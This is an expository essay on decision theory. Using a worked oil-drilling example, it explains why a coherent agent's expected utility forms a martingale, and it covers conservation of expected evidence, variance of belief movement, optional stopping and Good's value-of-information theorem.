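# Why an agent's expected utility does not rise as it gathers evidence

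## What expected utility measures, and what maximising it means

Expected utility is a number for ranking options whose results are uncertain. It is the average of how good an option's possible results are, weighted by how likely each one is. It is central to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. An agent is anything that holds beliefs, has preferences and acts on them, such as a person, a company or a computer program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the field's basic rule as "choose the act with the highest expected utility". The rule is about how people ought to choose, and it often fails to predict how they do.

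When an agent maximises expected utility, what it learns can change its expected utility. If it updates its beliefs coherently, it should not expect its expected utility to grow, although the word "maximises" may suggest that it should. A few definitions and a small example show why.

### Outcomes, utility and probability

An outcome, o, is a way things might turn out, described fully enough to include everything the agent cares about. Its utility, U(o), is a number that measures how good it is by the agent's own preferences. Bentham and Mill took utility to measure pleasure or happiness, but most decision theorists have dropped that reading. In the lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, utility covers whatever motivates the agent, so a soldier who accepts a painful death to save her comrades may well be maximising expected utility. An agent also need not care about its own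 forecasts. For example, wanting a cure for a disease is different from wanting to feel confident that one is coming.

We can assign utilities by looking at a person's choices between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains the method with three holidays. Suppose you like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, then find the chance of Cardiff that would make a lottery between those two trips exactly as attractive to you as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. If we had instead given Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would have a utility of 4, and both sets of numbers would describe the same preferences. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. An option therefore has no absolute utility, and a utility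 of 20 is high or low only in comparison with the utilities of the alternatives.

When outcomes are uncertain, ranking them is not enough to determine the best choice, because the relative spacing of their scores also matters. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a walker decides whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If getting wet scores 0, carrying the umbrella 5 and walking dry without it 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the scores are instead 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes stay in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4.

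The probability P(o) is the agent's degree of belief that o will happen, on a scale from 0 to 1. (Some theorists prefer to read it as an objective chance, and the formulas stay the same.) The expected utility of an option a is then

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

where the sum runs over all the outcomes and P(o | a) is the probability of o if the agent takes option a. Theorists disagree about how to read that "if" when a choice is evidence about something it cannot cause. In the example below the readings agree, because a decision to drill neither changes what lies underground nor gives any sign of it.

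*Expected utility agent*, by Yudkowsky and alexei, includes an exercise in which an action has a 50% chance of utility 20, a 25% chance of 35 and a 25% chance of 45. The action's expected utility is 30, although none of the three outcomes has that utility. Expected utility is an average over what might happen, so an agent may be certain that it will not receive that exact amount.

### The well and the survey

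A driller holds the right to drill at a site. If there is oil, drilling yields +100. If the site is dry, it yields −60. Not drilling yields 0 either way. She puts the chance of oil at 0.5, so

EU(drill) = 0.5 · 100 + 0.5 · (−60) = 20

and since 20 is more than 0, she should drill.

Harvard University's *Unit IV Case Study*, adapted from Raiffa's *Decision Analysis*, describes an oil "wildcatter", an independent prospector, who faces a 50% chance of losing $70,000 on a dry hole, a 30% chance of gaining $50,000 and a 20% chance of gaining $200,000. Drilling gains him $20,000 on average. But he would trade an even chance of $300,000 or nothing for a sure $100,000, even though the gamble averages $150,000. If breaking even has a utility of 0 for him and winning $300,000 has a utility of 1, then $100,000 has a utility of one half, although it is only a third of the money. The figures of +100 and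 −60 in the simpler example are utilities, so they already account for any such dislike of risk.

A seismic survey can give the driller some evidence about the rock before drilling. Its report is either favourable or unfavourable, and the probability of a favourable report is 0.8 if there is oil and 0.2 if the site is dry. Geophysicists similarly treat real surveys as imperfect information and apply Bayes' theorem to them. CSEG Recorder's *estimating the value of geophysics decision analysis* defends this approach as practical and conservative.

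What should the driller believe once she has the report? The standard answer is conditioning, which means replacing each probability with the probability given what she has observed. For any claim x and evidence e,

new P(x) = P(x | e) = P(x and e) / P(e)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks this into steps that anyone can do by hand. List the possibilities, drop to zero every one that the evidence rules out, then scale up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1 again. The driller starts with four possibilities:

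- oil and a favourable report, 0.4
- oil and an unfavourable report, 0.1
- a dry site and a favourable report, 0.1
- a dry site and an unfavourable report, 0.4

A favourable report eliminates the second and the fourth. What remains is 0.4 for oil and 0.1 for dry, which sum to 0.5, so she doubles both and arrives at 0.8 and 0.2. Bayes' rule packs the same steps into one line:

P(oil | favourable) = (0.8 · 0.5) / (0.8 · 0.5 + 0.2 · 0.5) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

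After an unfavourable report, the same calculation gives a chance of oil of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The chance of oil after a favourable report equals the survey's accuracy only because the driller began at even odds. If she had begun with a 0.1 chance of oil, a favourable report from the same survey would have raised it to about 0.31.

The new probabilities change the expected utility of drilling to 0.8 · 100 + 0.2 · (−60) = 68 after a favourable report and 0.2 · 100 + 0.8 · (−60) = −28 after an unfavourable one.

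### Policies and valuations

An agent that will learn something between one choice and the next has to choose more than a single act. It needs a policy, a rule that fixes what it does after every possible history:

π(h) = a

where h is everything that has happened so far and a is the action taken. "Drill whatever the report" is a policy, and so is "drill only if the report is favourable". The term is standard in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from numerical rewards. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the agent's goal there as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards from its starting state. Many systems use policies that look only at the present state of the world. A second book with the same main title, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), separates these from general policies, which may depend on the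 whole history, and the general kind is the one meant here.

Call an agent's current expected utility its valuation: the average utility of its plan, weighted by its present probabilities. In symbols,

V(h) = Σ P(o | h, π) · U(o)

The valuation depends on the history h, and so it can move whenever the agent observes something.

### Comparing options is not pushing up a gauge

In everyday speech, maximising something often means driving it upward. A firm that maximises its profits, for example, hopes to see them rise over time. Applied to decision theory, this meaning would suggest that an agent's job is to keep its expected utility rising, and that any fall shows the agent has made a mistake.

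Under the formal rule, an agent works out the expected utility of each option open to it now, using the probabilities it holds now, and picks the option with the highest. The rule does not require expected utility to rise over time. It is usually written with "arg max", which gives the option with the greatest score rather than the score itself. Adding 1,000 to every utility in the drilling example would raise every valuation by 1,000 without changing what the driller does. SPE's *Would You Know a Good Decision if You Saw One?*, an article for petroleum engineers, similarly holds that a good decision requires only identifying the best alternative, and that its exact value doesn't matter. The article adds that one can be clear about what to do without being certain what will happen.

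An agent can therefore choose perfectly at every step and still see its valuation fall. Suppose the driller has to sign a drilling contract before the survey report arrives, and that withdrawing afterwards would cost her 40. Signing is worth 20 and walking away is worth 0, so she signs. The report is unfavourable. Going ahead is now worth −28 and withdrawing is worth −40, so she goes ahead. The well is dry and she ends at −60. Her valuation fell from 20 to −28 to −60 because of bad luck, as she had no better option at either decision.

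People run three quantities together here. The utility achieved is the score of the outcome that actually comes about, and the driller learns it only when the drill reaches its target. The valuation is what she expects at a given moment, on the evidence she has. The change in valuation is the difference between one moment's figure and the next. The contract example has four possible histories, and the three quantities come apart in all of them:

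| Report | Well | Probability | Valuation at signing | Valuation after report | Utility achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Oil | 0.4 | 20 | 68 | 100 |
| Favourable | Dry | 0.1 | 20 | 68 | −60 |
| Unfavourable | Oil | 0.1 | 20 | −28 | 100 |
| Unfavourable | Dry | 0.4 | 20 | −28 | −60 |

In the second row, the driller's valuation rises by 48 when the report comes in, but she still loses 60. In the third, it falls by 48, but she strikes oil. A rise in valuation is good news because it means she now thinks a good outcome is more likely, but it is not itself the good outcome. Maximising expected utility means choosing with the aim of achieving utility, and it does not require expected utility to increase along the way.

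### The conservation property

Before the report arrives, the driller gives each possible report a probability of 0.5. Her expected valuation after reading it is therefore half of 68 plus half of −28, which is 20, the same as her present valuation. This is an instance of the conservation property: an agent's present valuation equals the average of the possible valuations after the next observation, each weighted by the agent's own probability of making that observation. The agent may be sure that the valuation will change, as the driller is, and still have no reason to expect it to rise or fall on average.

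A possible gain and a possible loss can balance even when they differ in size. Once a favourable report has raised her expected utility to 68, she has a 0.8 chance of gaining another 32 and a 0.2 chance of losing 128. Weighted by their probabilities, the gain and the loss are both 25.6, so they cancel.

Many readers will know this property as it applies to beliefs. The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* states it as a law of probability: the average of the probabilities you might hold after seeing the evidence must equal the probability you hold now, so you cannot expect any plan for gathering evidence to make you more confident of a fixed claim. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses the same fact to test language models, because the direction of a coherent reasoner's next update should not be predictable from its prior belief. The post *an extended class of utility functions* applies the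 law to expected utility. Its agent values money in proportion to the amount, so it rightly prefers a fair coin flip for $0 or $100, which is worth $50 to it, to a sure $49. After the coin lands, the bet is worth either $0 or $100.

Gathering evidence can still be worthwhile. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, proves the property for a program's belief that it will finish a task correctly, and remarks that readers often take the result to mean that waiting for more evidence is worthless. Waiting does not raise the expected belief, but it can lead to a better decision. The driller under contract will drill regardless of the report, so the survey cannot improve her decision. If she could walk away at no cost after an unfavourable report, her valuation would be higher than 20 before the survey began, because she would have a better plan available.

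## Why the expected change is zero, and how large the moves can be

The conservation property held for the driller under contract, and her case also shows why it holds in general. Her valuation is the sum, over her four possible histories, of each history's probability times its utility. These products are 40 (favourable report, oil), −6 (favourable, dry), 10 (unfavourable, oil) and −24 (unfavourable, dry). They sum to 20, with 34 coming from the two histories with a favourable report and −14 from the two with an unfavourable one.

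When the report arrives, the driller drops one pair of histories and divides the other pair's total by that pair's probability, 0.5, to get 68 or −28. To find what she should expect beforehand, she multiplies each of those figures by 0.5, which undoes the division and gives 34 and −14 again. They still sum to 20. She learns from the report which pair she is in, but this does not change the sum of the two pairs' totals.

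### The proof

Suppose an agent follows a fixed policy, and its next observation will be either e or not e. Every outcome o comes about either with e or without it, so its probability splits into two parts:

P(o) = P(e) · P(o | e) + P(not e) · P(o | not e)

Multiply both sides by U(o) and sum over all the outcomes. The left side becomes the present valuation V, and the right side becomes the average of the two valuations the agent might hold next:

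V = P(e) · V(e) + P(not e) · V(not e)

Since P(e) and P(not e) sum to 1, we can rearrange this as

P(e) · (V(e) − V) = P(not e) · (V − V(not e))

If learning e would raise the valuation, learning not-e must lower it, and the less likely outcome has the larger effect. For example, if a rise is nine times as likely as a fall, the fall is nine times as large as the rise.

The same steps work for any number of possible observations after any history h. Weight each possible next valuation by the probability of the observation that leads to it, then add up each outcome's probability across all the observations:

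Σₑ P(e | h, π) · V(h, e) = Σₑ Σₒ P(e | h, π) · P(o | h, e, π) · U(o) = Σₒ P(o | h, π) · U(o) = V(h)

This is a case of the law of iterated expectations, which holds that the average of the averages you might compute later is the average you compute now. If E stands for an expected value and Vₜ for the valuation at time t, the law takes one line:

E[Vₜ₊₁ | hₜ] = E[ E[U | hₜ₊₁] | hₜ ] = E[U | hₜ] = Vₜ

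A sequence of random quantities with this property is called a martingale. Its expected next value, given everything so far, is its present value. Applying this property repeatedly shows that the expected value stays the same over any number of steps. Before the survey, for example, the driller expects 20 both after the report and after the well, since half of 100 plus half of −60 is 20.

Besides the fixed policy, the proof relies on these assumptions:

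- The utility function stays fixed, so that every valuation in the sequence averages the same scores.
- The agent updates by conditioning, and now expects to do so.
- The expected utility is finite. If there are infinitely many outcomes and their utilities grow fast enough, the sum has no finite value and there is nothing to conserve.
- The probabilities that weight the possible observations are the agent's own.

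The last assumption is easy to overlook. A geologist who already knows that the site holds oil gives a favourable report a probability of 0.8, so he expects the driller's valuation to rise to 0.8 · 68 + 0.2 · (−28) = 48.8. He can predict the direction of the change because he knows something she doesn't. The assumption does not require her probabilities to be accurate. A driller with badly mistaken beliefs would also expect no change on average, but she might be wrong.

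A policy such as "drill only if the report is favourable" responds to evidence, but it is still fixed if the driller chooses it in advance.

### How much the valuation moves in total

Although the expected change is zero, the driller's valuation is certain to move, and she can work out how much movement to expect overall.

The measure we need is variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Before the survey, the driller's eventual utility is 100 or −60, each with a probability of 0.5. Both are 80 away from the mean of 20, so the variance is 80² = 6400. Her valuation reaches its final figure in two moves:

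- The report moves it by 48 up or down, and 48² = 2304.
- The well then moves it by either 32 or 128. After a favourable report the expected squared move is 0.8 · 32² + 0.2 · 128² = 4096, and after an unfavourable one it is the same.

The two figures sum to 6400, the variance she started with. To see why, write V₀ for the valuation before the report and V₁ for the valuation after it. The full distance from the first valuation to the eventual utility is the sum of two moves, and squaring it gives

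(U − V₀)² = (V₁ − V₀)² + (U − V₁)² + 2 · (V₁ − V₀) · (U − V₁)

After the report arrives, V₁ − V₀ is a known number, and by the conservation property the expected value of U − V₁ is zero. The last term therefore averages to zero, leaving only the two squares. The same argument extends to any number of moves.

The initial variance thus equals the expected sum of the squared moves. A better survey makes more of the movement happen earlier but does not increase this expected total. A perfect survey would move the valuation by 80 at once, and the well would then not change it. After a worthless survey, all 6400 would come from the well. The actual sum depends on whether the report is right. It is 2304 + 1024 = 3328 if the report is right, which has a probability of 0.8, and 2304 + 16384 = 18688 if it is wrong, which has a probability of 0.2. The average is again 6400.

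Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, prove this result for beliefs and then for expected values. For a belief with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p). In one of their examples, someone watches two tosses of a fair coin and tracks the probability that both land heads, which starts at 1/4. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to 0 and the squared moves total 1/16. If the first toss is heads, the probability rises to 1/2 and then goes to 0 or 1, for a total of 5/16. The average is 3/16, which equals the initial variance, 1/4 · 3/4. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) restates the result and stresses that it holds whatever process generates the evidence.

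That generality lets us test someone's changes of mind against the budget without knowing what evidence they saw. Augenblick and Rabin applied this test to more than three thousand forecasters, who had given probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events and updated them over time. On average, their beliefs moved 20% more than coherent updating allows. Prices in a large sports betting market moved by close to the right amount, after the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

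### When most of the news is good

The possible rises and falls must balance when each is weighted by its probability, but there need not be as many rises as falls. For example, a merchant's ship might have 100 days to sail, with a 0.1% risk of being lost each day. The voyage is worth 100 to him if the ship arrives and 0 if it is lost. The ship arrives with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905, so at departure he values the voyage at 90.48.

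Each safe day raises the merchant's valuation because one fewer day of danger remains. The first raises it by about 0.09 and the last by 0.1, and after fifty safe days it stands at 95.12. While the ship is afloat, each day has a 99.9% chance of passing safely, so he has a 90% chance of seeing a hundred rises in a row. Yet the expected change in his valuation is zero, because losing the ship on the first day would lower it by 90.48, which is 999 times the size of the rise, and the rise is 999 times as likely.

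Gains and losses also balance over the whole voyage. He has a probability of about 0.905 of gaining 9.52 and about 0.095 of losing 90.48, so the expected gain and the expected loss are both about 8.61. The initial variance is about 861, and almost all of it comes from the rare disaster, since the squared moves of a safe voyage add up to only about 0.9.

A long run of small rises is therefore weak evidence that an agent's valuation is drifting. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election unless he commits a gaffe on one of the remaining days. If he commits none, an observer's belief that he will win rises a little every day, and the total movement is tiny. They conclude that a single record of very small changes can't show that someone is updating incoherently. In the merchant's case, anyone who surveyed only the owners of ships that came home would find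 that all hundred changes in every record were rises, and would miss the sinkings that balance them.

### Limits on getting ahead

How likely is it that a valuation will ever climb to some high figure? Suppose an agent's utilities are never negative and its valuation is 20. Then the chance that the valuation ever reaches 80 is at most one quarter, however many observations the agent makes. To see this, imagine freezing the valuation when it first reaches 80. The histories in which that happens contribute at least 80 times their probability to the average, and the remaining histories contribute at least 0. Since the average has to be 20, the probability can't exceed 20/80. The general form, for any target c above the present valuation, is

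P(the valuation ever reaches c) ≤ V / c

This is a case of Doob's inequality. A prospect that turns out to be worth 80 with probability 1/4, and 0 otherwise, reaches the limit exactly. Applied to beliefs, the inequality implies that someone who gives a claim a 5% probability should end up certain of it at most 5% of the time.

The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, so we can meet the requirement that utilities are never negative by measuring them from the worst outcome. If the worst utility is w, the limit becomes (V − w) / (c − w). The driller's worst outcome has a utility of −60, so the chance that her valuation ever reaches 68 is at most 80/128, or 0.625. The actual chance is 0.6, because her valuation reaches 68 after a favourable report and passes 68 if she strikes oil after an unfavourable one.

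The driller cannot raise her expected valuation by choosing when to stop looking. Suppose she avoids hearing about the well after a favourable report, but waits for the result after an unfavourable one. She is still under contract, so the drilling goes ahead either way, and only her information changes. Her final valuation is 68 with a probability of 0.5, 100 with a probability of 0.1 and −60 with a probability of 0.4. It is above 20 in 60% of cases, but the average is 34 + 10 − 24 = 20.

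The optional stopping theorem generalises this. It states that a martingale's expected value at the moment of stopping equals its starting value, provided that the decision to stop uses only what the agent has seen so far and that at least one of these conditions holds:

- There is a fixed limit on the number of observations.
- The values stay within fixed bounds until the agent stops.
- The average waiting time is finite, and the average size of the next move never exceeds some fixed number.

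The betting systems called "martingales" in eighteenth-century France show how the result can fail without these conditions. In the simplest one, a gambler bets 1 on a fair coin and doubles the stake after each loss, so the first win recovers all losses and leaves a profit of 1. With unlimited money and time, the gambler is certain to win eventually and finish ahead. A gambler who can afford only ten bets gains 1 with probability 1023/1024 and loses 1023 with probability 1/1024, which averages to zero. If an agent's utilities have a best and a worst value, its valuation always stays within that range, so the second condition holds and no rule for when to stop gathering evidence can raise the expected valuation.

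### From fair games to rational belief

Paul Lévy introduced the concept of a martingale into probability theory in 1934, Jean Ville named it in 1939, and Doob developed much of the theory over the following years. Part of the aim was to prove that no betting system can beat a fair game. In 1940 Doob used a construction that turns any random quantity with a finite average into a martingale by taking its expected value given the information so far and recomputing it as more information comes in. A valuation is this construction applied to the utility of the eventual outcome. Doob's results are pure mathematics and don't establish how anyone ought to reason.

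Economists found the same pattern in prices. Samuelson (2015), in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*, a reprint of his 1965 paper, deduces that the next change in a price should be uncorrelated with the changes before it. He considers a futures market, where traders agree today on a price for goods they will exchange later. If today's price for December wheat is the expected value of the December price, then the expected gain from holding the contract is zero, by the law of iterated expectations. Traders then can't profit on average by extrapolating from past movements. Samuelson also treats a more general case in which the price grows at a constant average percentage rate. His result assumes that prices are properly anticipated, a condition real markets may not meet.

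In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen turned a related idea into a requirement on rational belief, which he named the reflection principle:

P(A | my later probability for A is r) = r

Your current probability for A, given that you will later assign it a probability of r, should be r. The driller satisfies this principle because she will later put the chance of oil at 0.8 only if she receives a favourable report, and given such a report the chance of oil is 0.8. Van Fraassen argued that people who violate the principle can accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Many philosophers reject it as a universal rule, since someone who expects to be drunk later has no reason to defer to what they will believe then.

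Averaging the reflection principle over every possible value of r gives the conservation property for beliefs, but the reverse does not follow, so zero expected change is necessary for coherent updating but not sufficient. For example, a driller who reads every report backwards moves to 0.8 after an unfavourable report and to 0.2 after a favourable one. Her average later belief is still 0.5 and her average later valuation is still 20, so she passes the test of zero expected change. She fails reflection because the real chance of oil is 0.2 when she moves to 0.8. The variance test would miss her error too, as Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that it can't detect errors in updating from a starting belief of one half. *Martingale Score* also tests whether language models' beliefs move in a predictable direction, not whether the models interpret the evidence correctly.

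Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* brought the averaged form to a wider audience as advice on how to reason. It opens with Friedrich Spee, a priest who in 1631 described the logic of witch trials. In that logic, an evil life proved the accused guilty, and so did a good one, because witches pretend to be virtuous. But if one of these observations raises the probability of guilt, the other must lower it. The essay also explains the merchant's situation in terms of belief, where a high chance of weak evidence in one direction must balance a low chance of strong evidence in the other. The underlying equation follows from the axioms of probability alone, but the essay also assumes that a reasoner's later belief will be the probability conditional on the evidence.

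The same mistake is possible with valuations. A manager might intend to raise his valuation of a project if a trial succeeds, and also if it fails, because the team will have learned something. If the plan stays the same in both cases, at least one of those judgements is wrong, or his present valuation is too low.

The belief version and the valuation version are nearly the same theorem. If utility is 1 when a claim is true and 0 when it is false, the valuation equals the claim's probability, so the belief version is a special case of the valuation version. Conversely, a valuation is a sum of the probabilities of outcomes, each multiplied by a fixed utility, so if the expected change in every probability is zero, the expected change in the valuation is also zero.

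A probability can move only so much because it always lies between 0 and 1, whereas a valuation has no built-in range. Someone who starts at one half and will eventually learn the truth has at most a 5% chance of squared moves totalling 5 or more, the equivalent of twenty swings of 50 percentage points. Augenblick and Rabin prove that, unless we know something about the possible outcomes, any sequence of expected values can be as likely as we please under some process that generates the evidence. They describe an expected value that moves back and forth between 0.01 and 0.99 a hundred times. If the only outcomes are 0 and 1, a coherent agent will almost never do this. If the outcomes are ten billion and minus ten billion, a coherent agent could do it almost every time, because each small move balances a tiny chance of an enormous move in the opposite direction. If we know the best and worst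 outcomes, the expected total of the squared moves is at most the distance from the valuation up to the best outcome times the distance down to the worst. For the driller this limit is 80 · 80 = 6400, which equals her expected total exactly because she has only two outcomes.

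## Why free evidence is still worth having

Although an agent cannot expect evidence to raise its expected utility, evidence is worth having when it can change what the agent does. The survey was no use to the driller under contract, because she was going to drill anyway. Suppose instead that she has signed nothing and can decide after reading the report. If it is favourable, drilling is worth 68, so she drills. If it is unfavourable, drilling is worth −28, so she walks away with 0. Before the report, her valuation is therefore 0.5 · 68 + 0.5 · 0 = 34, which is 14 more than the 20 that drilling without the report is worth.

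The survey changes what she does only when the report is unfavourable. The probability that the report is unfavourable and the site is dry is 0.4, and in that case she avoids a loss of 60, which is worth 24 on average. The probability that it is unfavourable but there is oil is 0.1, and then she misses a gain of 100, which is worth 10 on average. The survey therefore gains her 14 on average, but she might still end up worse off for having looked. Pettigrew (2024) warns in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* against treating the value of evidence as obvious, because even true evidence can mislead. We need a proof that the average savings always outweigh the average missed gains.

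### Good's theorem

In 1967, I. J. Good published a short proof that an agent with a choice to make expects to do at least as well by looking at free evidence first as by choosing immediately. The value of information is the difference in expected utility between these two options, which for the driller is 14.

Write EU(a | e) for the expected utility of act a given the observation e. An agent that chooses now must pick one act for all possible observations, so the best it can get is

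maxₐ Σₑ P(e) · EU(a | e)

An agent that looks first can pick a different act for each observation, and expects

Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ EU(a | e)

The two formulas differ only in the order of the sum and the maximum. The first formula uses the single act that is best overall. For any observation e, the best act given e does at least as well as that single act. Since this is true for every e, it is also true of the weighted sum, so the second formula's value is at least as large as the first's.

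Drilling contributes 34 to the driller's expected utility from the histories with a favourable report and −14 from those with an unfavourable one. If she chooses now, she has to take both or neither, so the best she can do is 34 − 14 = 20. If she looks at the report first, she can drill only if it is favourable, which gives her 34 + 0 = 34. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximise total income after tax. Giving each state the tax regime that suits it best does at least as well as imposing one regime on the whole country.

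We can also think of the survey as giving the driller more policies to choose from. Without it, she can drill, which is worth 20, or not drill, which is worth 0. With it, she can also drill only if the report is favourable, which is worth 34, or only if it is unfavourable, which is worth −14. She can still choose either of the original two policies, so her best policy with the survey can't be worse than her best policy without it.

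Evidence has positive value only if there is some chance that it will make the act the agent would otherwise have chosen no longer one of the best. Drilling is worth more than 0 whenever the chance of oil is above 0.375. A survey that is right 60% of the time would move the driller's chance of oil to 0.6 or 0.4, so she would drill after either report and the survey would be worth nothing to her. It starts to have value once it is right more than 62.5% of the time.

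Others found this result before Good. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms describes two manuscript pages from the 1920s in which Frank Ramsey sketched a version of it. Pettigrew credits Janina Hosiasson with the first published proof, in 1931, and Leonard Savage proved a form of it in 1954. In 1951 David Blackwell extended the idea to comparisons between experiments, showing when one experiment is at least as useful as another for every decision an agent might face.

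Ramsey's version uses a graph of the value of the best act against the agent's probability. For the driller, the graph is flat at 0 until the chance of oil reaches 0.375, then climbs in a straight line to 100. It is convex, so a straight line joining any two points on it never passes below it. The survey moves her probability from 0.5 to either 0.2 or 0.8, where the graph is at 0 and 68. The midpoint of the line joining those points is at 34, while the graph at 0.5 is at 20. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) explains why such graphs are convex. The expected utility of each act is a straight line in the probabilities, and the value of the best act is the highest of those lines at each point.

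Researchers still restate and use the theorem. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, prove it as a lemma for their theory of how buyers should price information, and correct a faulty version from earlier work. If x(I) is the best choice after seeing information I, their lemma is

E[U(x(I))] ≥ maxₓ E[U(x)]

They prove it in the same way, by comparing the informed choice with a fixed choice for each value of I and then averaging. They add that the lemma amounts to an agent trusting a better-informed version of itself. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) similarly proves that, for an agent acting over time, adding observations to its record never lowers the expected value of its best next action.

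Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also distinguish the value of information before the agent sees it from its value afterwards. A favourable report turns out to be worth nothing to the driller, because she would have drilled anyway. An unfavourable report is worth 28, because it stops her from making a choice worth −28. The average is 14, as before. A rise in valuation therefore doesn't measure how much the evidence has helped, since the useless report raises her valuation from 34 to 68 and the useful one lowers it to 0.

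### Where the gain appears

Good's theorem is consistent with the conservation property because the two make different comparisons. Good's theorem compares two plans at the same moment, here drilling blind (worth 20) and waiting for the report (worth 34). The conservation property compares one plan's value before and after the evidence arrives. Waiting is worth 34 before the report and either 68 or 0 after it, which averages 34.

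The appearance of conflict comes from tracking a different quantity, the value of the best act she could commit to immediately:

| | Before the report | After a favourable report | After an unfavourable report | Average after the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best present act | 20 | 68 | 0 | 34 |
| Whole plan | 34 | 68 | 0 | 34 |

The first row does rise on average. In symbols, if Bₜ is the value of the best present act, then

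Bₜ = maxₐ E[U(a) | hₜ] and E[Bₜ₊₁ | hₜ] ≥ Bₜ

A submartingale is a sequence whose expected next value is at least its present value. Good's theorem shows that the value of the best present act is a submartingale as long as the agent is free to choose. The value of the whole plan is a martingale, because "drill only if the report is favourable" is a fixed policy and the earlier proof applies to fixed policies. The first row starts lower because it leaves out a survey that the driller knows is coming.

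Her valuation includes the gain of 14 as soon as she knows that she will see the report. Suppose instead there is a 0.5 probability that a survey firm will offer her a free survey. Her valuation starts at 0.5 · 34 + 0.5 · 20 = 27. It rises to 34 if the offer comes and falls to 20 if it doesn't, so the expected change is again zero. For any probability q of an offer, her valuation starts at 20 + 14q. If q is 0.01, it starts at 20.14, and a 1% chance of rising by 13.86 balances a 99% chance of falling by 0.14. News that she will be able to learn something is itself evidence, so the conservation property applies to it too.

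### What else evidence improves

An agent can also expect evidence to raise the probability it gives to whichever hypothesis is true. Some writers call this the principle of predicted improvement. It is consistent with the conservation of belief, which applies to a fixed claim such as "there is oil". The driller doesn't know whether the true hypothesis is "oil" or "dry", so she can expect her probability for the truth to rise without expecting her probability for oil to move in either direction.

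With two hypotheses, the proof takes a few lines. Let p be her present probability for oil and q the probability she will have after the evidence. Once she holds q, she thinks there is a probability q that the site has oil, in which case she is giving the truth a probability of q. She thinks there is a probability 1 − q that it is dry, in which case she is giving the truth 1 − q. The probability she expects to be giving to the truth is therefore

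T(q) = q² + (1 − q)² = 1 − 2q + 2q²

At present it is T(p). Since the average of q is p, the expected improvement is

E[T(q)] − T(p) = 2 · (E[q²] − p²) = 2 · Var(q)

where Var(q) is the variance of q. A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if the evidence can't move her belief. The expected improvement is exactly twice the expected squared move.

Before the survey, the driller's expected probability for the truth is T(0.5) = 0.5. After it, her probability for the truth will be 0.8 if the report is right and 0.2 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.68. The increase of 0.18 is twice the variance of her probability for oil after the survey, which is 0.09. If the site holds oil, her probability for oil will rise to 0.68 on average, and if it is dry, it will fall to 0.32 on average. She considers the two cases equally likely, so her expected probability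 for oil is still 0.5.

Accuracy improves in a similar way. A proper scoring rule grades a forecast against what happens, and a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she actually holds. One such rule sets the penalty at the squared gap between the forecast and the truth, where the truth is 1 if there is oil and 0 if there isn't. At even odds, the driller's penalty is 0.25. After the survey, her expected penalty is 0.8 · 0.2² + 0.2 · 0.8² = 0.16.

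Good's theorem covers all proper scoring rules if we treat the forecast as the act and the score as its utility. Evidence lets the forecaster choose a better forecast, so her expected score can't get worse. The probability given to the truth needed its own proof because it is not a proper score. At 0.8, the driller would do better on average by reporting 1. Pettigrew credits Graham Oddie with a 1997 version of the theorem that concerns accuracy alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes the wider project of scoring beliefs by their value as beliefs, separately from the choices they lead to.

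The conservation property would still hold for an agent that valued accuracy for its own sake. If the driller cared only about her penalty and knew the survey was coming, she would already expect a penalty of 0.16, and the report would not change that expectation on average.

### What the theorem requires

The first condition is that gathering the evidence costs nothing. Ahmed and Salow count money, time and lost opportunities as costs. The agent subtracts any such cost from the value of information, so the driller should accept the survey at any cost below 14 units of utility. Acting on the evidence may also be costly. If withdrawing from the project after a bad report costs her c, the survey is worth 0.5 · (28 − c), or nothing once c reaches 28. The survey was worthless to the driller under contract because withdrawing would have cost her 40.

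Gathering the evidence must also leave the situation unchanged. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and tests it by lighting it, which uses it up.

The agent must update by conditioning and be sure that it will. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, gives an example of an agent that overreacts to evidence. The agent can do nothing and get 0, or take a gamble that pays 20 in a good state and −30 in a bad one, so the gamble is worthwhile only if the good state has a probability above 0.6. The agent starts at 0.5. A signal should move it to either 0 or 9/16, both below 0.6, so it should always decline. But it overreacts to the encouraging signal, moves to 5/8 and takes the gamble, which has an expected value of −1.875 at the correct probability of 9/16. Without the signal, it would have declined and got 0. An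 agent that underreacts, by moving only part of the way to the correct probability, never does worse with a signal than without one, though it may do worse with a more informative signal than with a less informative one. Among the rules Whitmeyer considers, which distort the correct probabilities in the same way whatever the source of the evidence, only Bayes' rule ensures that more information never hurts in any decision and that strictly more information helps in some.

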